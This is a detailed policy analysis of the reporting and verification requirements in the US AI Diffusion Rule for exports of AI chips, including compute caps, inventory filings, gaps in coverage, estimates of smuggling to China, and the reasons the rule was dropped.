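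With 6 billion TPP at home, the company meets every condition, though it has no room left in Malaysia. With 3.5 billion and the same foreign figures, it breaks all three. Export records could not show how much the company has at home, because a sale from one American company to another is not an export, and a company that makes chips for its own use may not record a sale at all. BIS would depend on the company's twice-yearly reports and on its own power to audit them. A seller with an order for Malaysia would know even less, since it could confirm that the buyer was a UVEU but not that the buyer had room left there.

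The shares could also change without any new shipment abroad. If the company retired old chips in Texas, its worldwide total would fall and Malaysia's share would rise above 7 percent. It is unclear whether this would break the rule, because under the guidelines a UVEU may not "transfer or install" more than the permitted share, and the company would have done neither in Malaysia. For the 50 percent limit, the guidelines have BIS measure the share on the reporting dates, 1 February and 1 August, so a company could apparently exceed the limit between those dates.

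### Newer chips under the same caps

Nvidia's B200, one generation newer than the H100, performs roughly 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 times the H100's. The national allocation would cover about 50,000 H100s but only about 22,000 B200s. A buyer under LPP could get about 750 B200s a year instead of 1,700 H100s, and an NVEU's limit for 2027 would be about 141,000 B200s instead of 320,000 H100s.

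The permitted computing power, as measured by TPP, is the same in each case. If BIS had capped the number of chips, a country could have more than doubled its computing power by buying the newer model. TPP is a rougher measure for chips that are especially fast with short numbers. The EAR uses a chip's highest TPP across bit lengths, so a chip built mainly for 4-bit work could use up a cap faster than its 16-bit speed would suggest.

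But the computing power needed to develop the most advanced models was also growing, while the national allocation was fixed through 2027. In the first quarter of 2025, the allocation was 25% larger than the limit for a single NVEU. By 2027, the NVEU limit would have risen to more than six times the allocation, and BIS had set that limit about a year behind the frontier.

A UVEU's allowance abroad would instead have grown as the company upgraded its data centers at home. If the company with 10 billion TPP replaced 100,000 H100s in the United States with the same number of B200s, its worldwide total would rise to about 12 billion TPP, and its limit for Malaysia from 700 million to about 841 million.

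## What would companies have had to report?

Reporting requirements under the AI Diffusion Rule would have varied by company. Data-center owners with advance approval would have filed an inventory of their chips twice a year, while most buyers in listed countries would have filed nothing. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions in total, including license applications, filings under license exceptions, stored records and export declarations. BIS estimated that the slowest of these, a filing under an exception, takes 1.5 hours on average, so all 800 would have taken companies about 1,200 hours at most. The estimate does not list the twice-yearly inventories separately.

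### Certificates and notices for small buyers

Under LPP, the buyer signed a certificate, and the seller had to email a copy to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) within 30 days of the shipment. BIS's model certificate has spaces for the buyer's name, a general description of the goods with their control entries, the signature and the date. In it, the buyer also promises to keep the chips from prohibited users and uses, and states that it has not yet reached the yearly limit. The certificate has no space for the number of chips, their TPP or the address where they will run. BIS's sample description of the goods, "Boards classified under ECCN 4A090.a", does not include a quantity.

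The certificate might not show which country the chips were in. LPP defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a certificate could name a parent in Mumbai for chips that its subsidiary operates in Brazil.

Sellers also had to notify BIS before making a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Read literally, the codified text covers only shipments of exactly that amount, but the preamble applies the duty to shipments of "more than" 3.2 million. BIS presumably meant the figure as a minimum, since few shipments would match it exactly. The text does not list what the notice must contain.

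A seller could avoid the notice by splitting an order, because LPP has no limit on the number of shipments. For example, the Indian university's 500 H100s could travel in three shipments of about 2.6 million TPP each. BIS would receive three certificates and no advance notice. From the certificates, it could infer only that the university had received fewer than about 600 H100s, because three shipments below the threshold could not contain more.

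The buyer itself had to file only one notice, which it sent to BIS as soon as it received the shipment that used up its yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP. A buyer that stopped at 26 million TPP did not have to file. Read literally, the rule might not have required a notice even from a buyer that took as many H100s as it could, because 1,699 of them come to just under the limit and one more would exceed it.

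### What a data center owner told BIS before approval

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have known much more about validated end users, starting with their applications. Its *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants to give the physical address of each place where they would use the chips, so BIS would have had it even if the public list showed only a corporate office. They also had to describe their owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, the performance of the items they wanted, their security arrangements, and how much computing power each end use would need.

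An NVEU applicant also had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it, and describe how it could verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS gave the example of ping times, which measure how long a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server and return. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 4 milliseconds can be no more than about 400 kilometers away. But Singapore is only about 300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would not prove that the chips were still in Malaysia. The applicant only had to describe its method, and the supplement does not require it to send BIS the results.

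### The twice-yearly inventory

Once approved, both UVEUs and NVEUs had to file a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" each 1 February and 1 August. This duty is in paragraph 10 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for validated end users. The report would go to BIS and other agencies, and it had to cover the company's parents and subsidiaries as well as the company itself. It had two parts:

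- **Paragraph 10(a)** asks for the quantities and types of advanced AI chips that the company bought, received approval to export, reexported, transferred and installed.
- **Paragraph 10(b)** asks for a breakdown of the company's total computing power, including chips that it had transferred but not yet installed. It also asks for information about chips that the company had lost, damaged, relocated or resold, or that had failed.

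BIS could use the information about losses and resales to check one report against the next. Suppose an NVEU reports 10,000 H100s at a site in August. By February it has received another 2,000, while 150 have failed and it has sold 350. Its February report should show 11,500. If officials visit and count only 11,200, the company would have to explain the missing 300.

But the guidelines do not ask for serial numbers. Officials could use the report to check how many chips were on site, but not whether a particular chip was the one a supplier had shipped there.

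### An apparent drafting mistake in paragraph 10(a)

The two parts of paragraph 10 cover different countries. Paragraph 10(a) covers data centers everywhere except in Macau, the D:5 countries and any "countries not listed" in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5, which leaves only the listed countries. Read literally, it would require a company to itemize its chips in Ireland and Japan but not those in Malaysia or the UAE, even though the latter two are in the middle tier, where the caps were meant to limit chips. Paragraph 10(b) excludes only the D:5 countries and Macau, so it clearly covers Malaysia and the UAE, as well as the United States.

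To check a company's report by counting machines, an inspector would need the quantities and types in paragraph 10(a), not just the total in paragraph 10(b). Suppose a Japanese company has 60,000 H100s in Portugal. Under paragraph 10(b), BIS would learn that the company had about 950 million TPP there, but roughly 26,000 B200s could produce the same total.

The word "not" is probably a mistake. BIS describes the middle tier in paragraph 12 of the same guidelines with almost the same list of exclusions, but without "not". Without it, paragraph 10(a) would require companies to itemize their chips in the middle tier and give totals for everywhere outside D:5 and Macau. That division would make sense, because BIS worried more about diversion from the middle tier.

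BIS could also have argued that the existing text was broad enough. The opening sentence requires a "complete" accounting, and paragraphs 10(a) and 10(b) only state what it must include. The limit on countries might apply only to the last item in paragraph 10(a), installed chips. Companies would then have to report purchases and transfers for the middle tier, even if they did not have to report chips installed there.

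The preamble does not settle the matter, because it describes the UVEU and NVEU authorizations at some length but does not discuss paragraph 10. BIS said it wanted visibility into the locations of chips, which favors a broad reading, but it gave that as a reason for the worldwide license requirement, not as an explanation of this report. A company with data centers in the middle tier would have been wise to itemize the chips there anyway, since BIS could audit the company and revoke its status.

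### Notices, audits and stored records

A UVEU could build data centers in many countries under one approval, so it had to notify BIS 180 days before anyone shipped chips to a new one, according to the preamble. BIS would use the time to add the site to the public list. Until then, the company could show its suppliers the authorization letter from BIS.

The guidelines also required a UVEU to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its authorization, or before building or installing a data center in a country it had not mentioned in earlier notices. BIS could respond by requiring a license or setting further conditions. The notice requirement did not apply to moves within a country, or to NVEUs, which had a separate approval for each country. If a UVEU moved 10,000 chips between two existing sites in Japan on 2 February, BIS might not learn of it until August.

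All validated end users had to work with their suppliers on a security plan for shipments that included a chain of custody, measures against theft and tampering, and an inventory on arrival. They had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. They also had to report joint ventures with companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and investments from those companies, except for small holdings that BIS exempted.

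A validated end user had to notify BIS if it failed to meet any requirement. It also had to keep its records for five years, produce them on request and cooperate when BIS audited its records or facilities. An outside assessor accredited under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, had to certify the user's cybersecurity each year. This certification concerned security controls, so the assessor would not have had to count the chips.

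Paragraph 15 required validated end users to keep logs of chip usage, including when customers fine-tuned models (trained existing models further). Companies did not have to file these logs, but BIS could ask for them. They had until January 2026 to comply with this paragraph and the one requiring annual certification.

### What the October 2024 program asked about customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked for more information about customers in its original data-center program. Under its *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (2024), an approved data center had to file reports by 15 January and 15 July. It had to give its current inventory, when it received the items, and who received them. It also had to describe how it was using its computing power and list its current customers and what each was doing.

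Companies that reexported goods to these data centers had to file their own reports twice a year, listing the name and address of each data center, the country, and the quantity, value and control entry of the goods. BIS could therefore compare what a reexporter reported delivering with what the data center reported receiving.

The 2025 guidelines require more information about the chips themselves. Companies must report figures for each facility, cover parents and subsidiaries, and include losses and resales. But paragraph 10 does not require information about customers. NVEUs had to list their customers when they applied, but that requirement does not apply to UVEUs. Under the 2024 program, companies also had to report material changes to their applications, though a customer list would quickly go out of date if a data center rented out capacity by the hour.

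The guidelines do not state whether the new inventory replaced the older reports. If BIS kept both, data centers would have had four filing dates a year, and BIS would have received regular information about customers as well as detailed chip counts. The customer information would have helped BIS check limits on AI training, because the company that owns a cluster may not be the one training a model on it.

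### Buyers in listed countries

Under AIA, the seller had to send the buyer's certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The French company that ordered 5,000 H100s for its data center near Paris would sign a certificate, but the seller would keep it on file and not have to send it to BIS.

Even a certificate that reached BIS would have left out the quantity and the data center, though it named the owner and the general type of goods. The buyer signed it only once for each seller, so BIS would not have learned from it whether a company that had passed 16,000 H100s went on to buy 100,000.

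The filing threshold is also hard to apply. The seller had to file before the "initial" shipment, but a buyer might pass 253 million TPP only on its fifth order. The text sets no period for the cumulative total and does not specify whether chips from other sellers count. For LPP, by contrast, BIS made clear that the limit covered all sellers over one calendar year. The opening paragraph of the AIA section requires sellers to submit the certificate to BIS without mentioning a threshold, but BIS probably intended the threshold to apply, since the preamble repeats it.

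### Factories and license holders

For ACM, the only special record BIS required was the seller's own count of the items entering and leaving each facility. It did not require a certificate, an advance notice or a regular report. Because each seller kept its own count, a factory with five suppliers might appear in five separate tallies, none of them complete. Sellers also had to record only the number of items, not their TPP, so the records might not distinguish H100s from B200s.

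The application for an individual license gave BIS the best description of a single sale, since it included the purchase order and the total TPP of each item. BIS also encouraged applicants to explain their TPP calculation in a letter. The preamble mentions no general duty to report deliveries afterwards, though BIS could make such reports a condition of a license.

### New codes in export declarations

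On 29 January 2025, export filers received notice of three new codes in AES. *New BIS License Type C75* lists C75 for LPP, and *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* lists C76 for UVEUs and C77 for NVEUs. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's part 740, exporters must enter the matching code and the control entry on any declaration they file for a shipment under a license exception. Declarations under AIA and ACM would therefore also have had to identify the exception.

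AES could automatically reject some incorrect filings. Under *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), it would return a "fatal error" if a filer entered the LPP code with a D:5 country or with a control entry that LPP did not cover. But AES could not check whether the buyer had room left under its yearly limit.

Officials could use the LPP code to match one country's declarations with the buyers' certificates. Declarations include the quantity and the consignee, which would partly make up for the certificates' lack of detail. Officials would still have to work out the TPP. A thousand chips under entry 3A090.a could be H100s with 15.8 million TPP in total or B200s with 36 million, and one unit under 4A090.a could be a server containing eight chips.

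Shipments under the NVEU code could contain items other than AI chips. AES accepted the code with most control entries, and the data-center program had covered other controlled equipment that a data center needed. An official counting chips would therefore have to search by control entry as well as by code.

### The information by route

The table shows what BIS would have received under each route, apart from export declarations. "On file" means companies had to keep the information but did not have to send it to BIS.

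| Route | Owner | Data center or other site | Quantity or TPP | Use or customers | Losses, moves and resales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA | Only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP | No | No, apart from passing the threshold | Promises about use only | No |
| ACM | No | On file, for each facility | Number of items on file | No | Items entering and leaving, on file |
| LPP | Ultimate parent | No | Notices of large shipments and of a full yearly limit | Promise about use only | No |
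| UVEU | Yes | Yes | Twice a year, though the text is unclear on chip counts in the middle tier | Planned uses in the application; usage logs on file | Twice a year, with 60 days' notice of moves between countries |
| NVEU | Yes | Yes | Twice a year, with the same uncertainty | Planned uses and customers in the application; usage logs on file | Twice a year |
| Individual license | Purchaser and end user | Addresses of the parties, which may not be the site | Planned quantity and TPP | Planned end use | Only if BIS made it a condition |

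## How much of the world's AI computing power would the records have covered?

If the five largest owners of AI chips, all American, had become UVEUs, BIS would have received regular inventories of roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Without those five companies, the inventories would probably have covered less than a tenth. No company had to become a UVEU, so the rule's coverage would have depended largely on whether a few companies wanted to build data centers in the middle tier.

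### What a usable count needs

To check a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to know how many chips exist, what type they are, where they are and who owns them. They would also need updates after delivery and some evidence that doesn't come from the owner. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for halting dangerous training runs and list similar requirements: a global chip registry, a chain of custody, identity checks on buyers, and location checks after the sale. They treat verification as a separate step from enforcement because they expect companies to get around rules covertly if no one checks compliance afterwards.

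The AI Diffusion Rule recorded ownership best, since most of its routes depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters. It recorded quantity and type less well. License applicants and validated end users had to tell BIS how many chips were involved, but the certificates for AIA and LPP had no space for quantities. Only validated end users had to report their chips by facility, or to report losses, moves and resales at regular intervals. No route required an outsider to confirm the count.

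BIS could not have solved the problem by adding the routes together, because the same chips could appear under two of them. If a Portuguese telecom company sold 1,000 licensed H100s to an NVEU, the chips would appear in both the license records and the NVEU's inventory, with no serial numbers to show they were the same ones.

### How much computing power there was, and who had it

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Its *AI Chip Sales* relies mainly on company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports to estimate how many chips the major designers have sold. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's top speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. For most chips, one H100-equivalent is about 15,800 TPP.

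Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. That is about 316 billion TPP, or 400 times the national allocation of one middle-tier country. About 16 million of the H100-equivalents were in operation if data centers take three months to install new chips, or about 12 million if they take six.

Even the total sold is uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a lower figure in January 2026, when Epoch AI published its sales database. In April, Epoch corrected an error that had inflated the total in its ownership data by about 1 million, or 5 percent.

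Most of this computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share from 2022 to June 2026 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, including chips made in China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, gives the US share of new computing power as 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The US share of everything sold by the end of 2025 must therefore be between 60 and 72 percent. It is probably near the top of that range, because companies sold about 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025. The estimates below use 70 percent.

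Other sources give similar figures for the United States but differ on China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power and China had 15 percent, though its dataset covers only large clusters. The think tank IFP also puts the US share at roughly 75 percent. China's share is harder to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on clusters, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems and China discloses little.

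Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 25 percent, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that three-quarters of this came from chips that Google designed.

### An estimate for each route

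Epoch's ownership figures don't show where the chips are, and its country figures don't show who owns them. Both are needed to work out which route would have applied, so the following estimate combines them:

- The five companies had 71 percent and China had about 10 percent, which leaves 19 percent for all other owners.
- The United States had 70 percent and China 10 percent, which leaves 20 percent for the rest of the world.
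- Projects that governments outside the United States supported made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, but no more than about 81 percent, because Google's own chips provide about 19 percent. The government-backed projects therefore come to between 7.5 and 12 percent of the world total. Since companies own most of these projects, 10 percent is a reasonable guess for all non-Chinese owners abroad other than the five companies.
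- Subtracting that 10 percent from the 19 percent leaves 9 percent for other owners in the United States. Subtracting it from the 20 percent leaves 10 percent for what the five companies had abroad.

None of these sources divides the foreign total between listed and middle-tier countries, so the table splits the other owners' 10 percent evenly. It also assumes the rule was in full effect and all five companies had become UVEUs.

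| Owner and location | Share of world total | Million H100-equivalents | What BIS would have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five companies, in the United States | 61% | 12.2 | UVEU inventories |
| The five companies, abroad | 10% | 2.0 | UVEU inventories, and some AIA certificates |
| Other owners in the United States | 9% | 1.8 | Nothing, unless the owner was a validated end user |
| Other owners in listed countries | 5% | 1.0 | AIA certificates from large buyers |
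| Other owners in the middle tier | 5% | 1.0 | NVEU inventories, license applications or LPP certificates |
| China | 10% | 2.0 | Nothing |

UVEU inventories would have covered 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and NVEU inventories might have brought the total to about 75 percent. If Google had not joined, the total would have been about 50 percent. If every other owner in the United States had also become a UVEU, it would have been about 85 percent. The split between chips at home and abroad is the weakest part of the estimate, but it hardly affects these totals, because a UVEU would have had to report its chips in both places.

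Most of the 5 percent in the last middle-tier group would probably have gone to NVEUs. Each country's allocation was about 50,000 H100s, so licensed chips would have reached 1 million only if 20 countries had used their full allocations. LPP would have covered even less, since about 118 buyers would have had to buy up to their yearly limit to account for 1 percent of the world total.

ACM doesn't appear in the table because it covered chips on their way to an owner, though it could have applied to many chips at any one time. Epoch counts a chip as sold when the designer delivers it to its immediate customer, which may be a server factory. Some of the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025 were therefore probably still in factories and warehouses at the end of the year.

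### Which chips the records would have missed

Chips sold within the United States made up about 70 percent of the world total, and none of them needed an export authorization. BIS would have known about them only from UVEU totals. They included many of Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, which it makes with the chip company Broadcom and buys from it. Google had about 3.75 million H100-equivalents of TPUs worldwide. Other owners in the United States included CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and xAI, which had about 3 percent of the world total. Each would have had little reason to apply for UVEU status unless it wanted to build in the middle tier. This gap in the records would have grown, because the US share of new computing power kept rising.

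Sixty-three companies in listed countries could have owned all one million H100s in the table without sending BIS any AIA certificates, if each had owned 15,900, just under the filing threshold.

Many AI servers are assembled outside the United States. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Taiwan supplied 36 percent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 percent. US customs records a server as an import when it arrives, but a server shipped directly from a Mexican factory to Brazil appears in neither the import records nor AES. For that server, BIS would have had only the records produced by the route the seller used under the rule.

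**Chips delivered before May 2025.** Companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025, or 60 percent of the total sold by the end of the year. Validated end users would have had to include older chips in their inventories. But license applications and certificates described new shipments, so a Japanese company that had bought 20,000 H100s in 2024 and nothing since would not have appeared in the rule's records. This gap would have shrunk quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, according to Epoch AI, a sixth of what all companies had sold by mid-2025.

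The records would not have covered chips made and sold in China, because a Chinese company that buys Huawei chips for a data center in China doesn't report the purchase to BIS. These chips are a small part of the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But they matter for an agreement that includes China, since inspectors would have to rely on Chinese declarations for them. The records would also have left out the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the earlier controls.

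The rule required authorization for many resales of chips after delivery, but if an owner resold chips without it, the records would still have shown them with the first buyer. Such sales are difficult to trace even for the manufacturer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a market with a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know, or have reason to know, that it plans to divert the chips.

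### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is the largest public estimate. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, China would have obtained more computing power through smuggling than legally.

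Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. In one, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged were missing or diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases. It considered detection rates from 10 to 80 percent, with a median assumption that about a quarter of the smuggling had been discovered. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

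For the other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the amount each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for chips that didn't pass through them. The result was about 700,000. Epoch then averaged the simulations from the two methods to produce the final estimate. Although Epoch gave more weight to the estimate based on allegations, the combined median is nearer the higher figure because both distributions have a long tail of high values.

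Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged chips: the US indictment of people connected with the server maker Supermicro, and reporting about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations in Epoch's list. If the Megaspeed chips never went to China, the alleged total would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's, but the ranges overlap. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk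 later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modeled the gray market partly on the CNAS method. All three also depend on a few news investigations.

In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because it can also arise when countries value goods or record goods in transit differently. But the two governments recorded the same trade separately, which provides a check that the rule's own records did not.

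If chips had been smuggled into China, the rule's records would not have shown them there and might still have counted them in the country where the first buyer had said they would be.

### One server, three routes

Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds a server with eight H100s (about 126,600 TPP) for a data center in Malaysia. The chips reach the factory under ACM, so the supplier keeps a count of the items going in and out. When the server leaves, the companies produce an invoice and an air waybill, and customs officials in Taiwan and Malaysia record the shipment. BIS can ask the companies for their documents, but it doesn't automatically receive any of these records.

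The remaining records depend on the buyer. The table compares a US cloud company, a Malaysian telecom company and a Malaysian university.

| Stage | US cloud company, as a UVEU | Telecom company, under a license | University, under LPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shipment | The company has notified BIS of the data center, and BIS has listed it | An application names the parties, the eight chips and their TPP | The university signs a certificate without a quantity or address |
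| Running total | The company checks its own worldwide shares | BIS adds 126,600 TPP to Malaysia's licensed total | The university adds 126,600 TPP to its own yearly total |
| Departure from Taiwan | No AES declaration | No AES declaration | No AES declaration |
| Soon after the shipment | The company checks the delivery and keeps a record | Nothing, unless the license requires a report | The seller emails the certificate to BIS |
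| Next February or August | The server is in the data center's inventory | Nothing | Nothing |
| If the server breaks | The next inventory includes the loss | Nothing | Nothing |

Two years later, an official wants to know where the server is. For the cloud company, the official can check the Malaysian data center's latest inventory, which should include the server's computing power. For the telecom company, the official can learn that BIS approved eight H100s, but not whether the company ever received them. For the university, the official has a certificate for an unspecified number of servers under entry 4A090.a.

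A stop in California would have added an AES declaration, which would have helped most with the university, since its certificate lacked a quantity.

### Could BIS have checked what companies reported?

Nearly every record in the example begins with a statement by the buyer or seller. BIS could test these statements with an end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. BIS has a small number of export control officers at US embassies and consulates to do these checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too costly and labor-intensive to be routine, and recommend them for high-risk exports.

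Avellar and Grunewald also describe the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, which they think would not fully close the gap. BIS has access to Automated Export System (AES) filings and legal authority to compare them with licenses, invoices and shipping documents, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so. They rate the effectiveness of such checks as low because companies can forge papers or hide behind complicated ownership.

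An inspector in a server hall also needs a list to check the machines against. License applications and export declarations give the total number of chips a company has received over time, which may differ from what it has now. The inventories of validated end users would have been better, but they still lacked serial numbers, and inspections would have been much slower without them. If 3 percent of a data center's chips are missing, an inspector with a list of serial numbers can ask to see 100 chips chosen at random from it and have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.97^100). With only a total, the inspector has to count every chip to notice the same shortage.

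Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit a site. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants misled inspectors about whether the equipment was still there. Inspectors can also confirm only what they have been told to look for. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which concentrated on inspecting individual facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s. An AI developer that wanted to hide a training run would similarly leave the data center out of its reports.

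BIS could have looked for missing chips by asking the few companies that design most AI chips how many they had shipped, then subtracting the number that owners reported in their inventories. The designers' sales records would have been partly independent of the owners' reports. But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so BIS would have had to trace many chips through those companies too. Public estimates are too rough for this comparison. The error that Epoch corrected in April 2026, about 1 million H100-equivalents, was larger than its median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

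This difficulty applies to export controls in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that they rely on regulators being able to verify the end user and end use after a sale, and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide the means to do either. US intelligence agencies may know more than these records contain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate for China, but argues that it would need customer information to know how Chinese companies use their computing power.

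### Would reports from five companies have been enough?

The gaps arguably matter less than their number suggests. Five companies hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so BIS could have learned more from their five reports than from thousands of license applications. Those reports would have covered Google's own chips, chips delivered before 2025 and servers that never passed through a US port. They would also have given totals by facility, which Epoch's ownership data lacks. The five are large American companies with a lot to lose from making false statements to a US regulator that could audit their records.

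This argument is strong if the purpose is to follow national trends or find the largest data centers, but weaker if it is to enforce a limit on training. One percent of the world total at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching the rule's training threshold in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, so that 1 percent would have been enough for six such runs at once. The 29 percent outside the five companies would have been enough for nearly 180, if its owners had brought the chips together in suitable clusters.

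The reports would also have named the owners of the chips, who often aren't the companies that train models on them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used an estimated 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

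Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips in other countries provided about a fifth of China's computing power and about a third of the computing power it could use to train the most advanced models.

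## Why was the rule opposed, and why was it dropped?

Most opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule objected to its limits on chip sales. They said less about the reports it required, and one of the harshest critics, an Oracle executive, wanted the government to find out who controlled the largest clusters. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with friendly countries. In its announcement, the administration did not discuss the information BIS would lose.

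### Would buyers have turned to Chinese suppliers?

The critics' main prediction was that buyers who ran into the caps would turn to China. Oracle's Ken Glueck made it before BIS published the rule. In December, Glueck (2024) predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. In early January, Glueck (2025) claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the draft would shrink the global chip market for US companies by 80 percent.

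That figure is hard to reconcile with where the chips are. Only about 20 percent of the world's AI computing power was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025, and part of that was in listed countries, where most buyers faced no cap. Glueck may have been thinking of future customers, but he did not explain how he calculated the figure.

In a public comment on the rule (docket BIS-2025-0001), the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all US chip industry revenue, described how the shift might happen. If the caps made American suppliers look unreliable, customers would accept less advanced systems from elsewhere and design their data centers without American chips. The association pointed out that Alibaba and Huawei were already selling cloud services in emerging markets. But one of its examples, Huawei's expansion in Egypt, dates from May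 2024, eight months before the rule. Breaking Defense (2025) compared the risk to what arguably happened with drones, when the United States limited its exports and Chinese models spread around the world.

AI chips are much harder to make than drones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that China could not offer a comparable product. Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about half as many operations per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Only 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips were made without defects, a share that had not improved since 2020. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly thought Chinese chips and software were years from being a viable alternative.

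Chinese supply was still large compared with the caps. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supported strong controls, cited reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had, despite sanctions, made enough dies for Huawei to build a million 910Cs. By Anthropic's performance figures, those chips would have a combined TPP of about 12.5 billion, nearly 16 times the cap for one country. Huawei could therefore have supplied a few countries with as much computing power as their caps allowed, if it had been willing to export chips that Chinese developers also wanted.

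Evidence from 2025 and 2026 cannot settle the question, because BIS never enforced the caps. Most middle-tier buyers could still buy American chips without a license, so any that bought Chinese chips instead were not forced to by a cap. The threat of caps might have led some to look for other suppliers. Nvidia claimed in January 2025 that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests", but gave no examples.

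China, where American controls on advanced AI chips did apply, offers an imperfect comparison. Chinese customers bought Huawei's chips, but smugglers also brought in an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so demand for American chips remained strong even among those with the most reason to switch. Huawei also had few chips to spare, since its output was a small fraction of Nvidia's.

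A large shift was therefore unlikely in the short term. It was more plausible over a longer period, because foreign orders could have helped Chinese companies improve their chips and software. But China was promoting its technology abroad regardless of the caps. In December, seven months after BIS dropped them, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party was "doubling down on AI diffusion".

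### Friendly countries in the middle tier

Fortune (2025) reported that countries as well as companies "made their displeasure known". The middle tier included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Mexico, all close partners of the United States. Morrison Foerster noted that EU officials feared the rule would limit Europe's access to chips. In a statement on 13 January 2025, the European Commission described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

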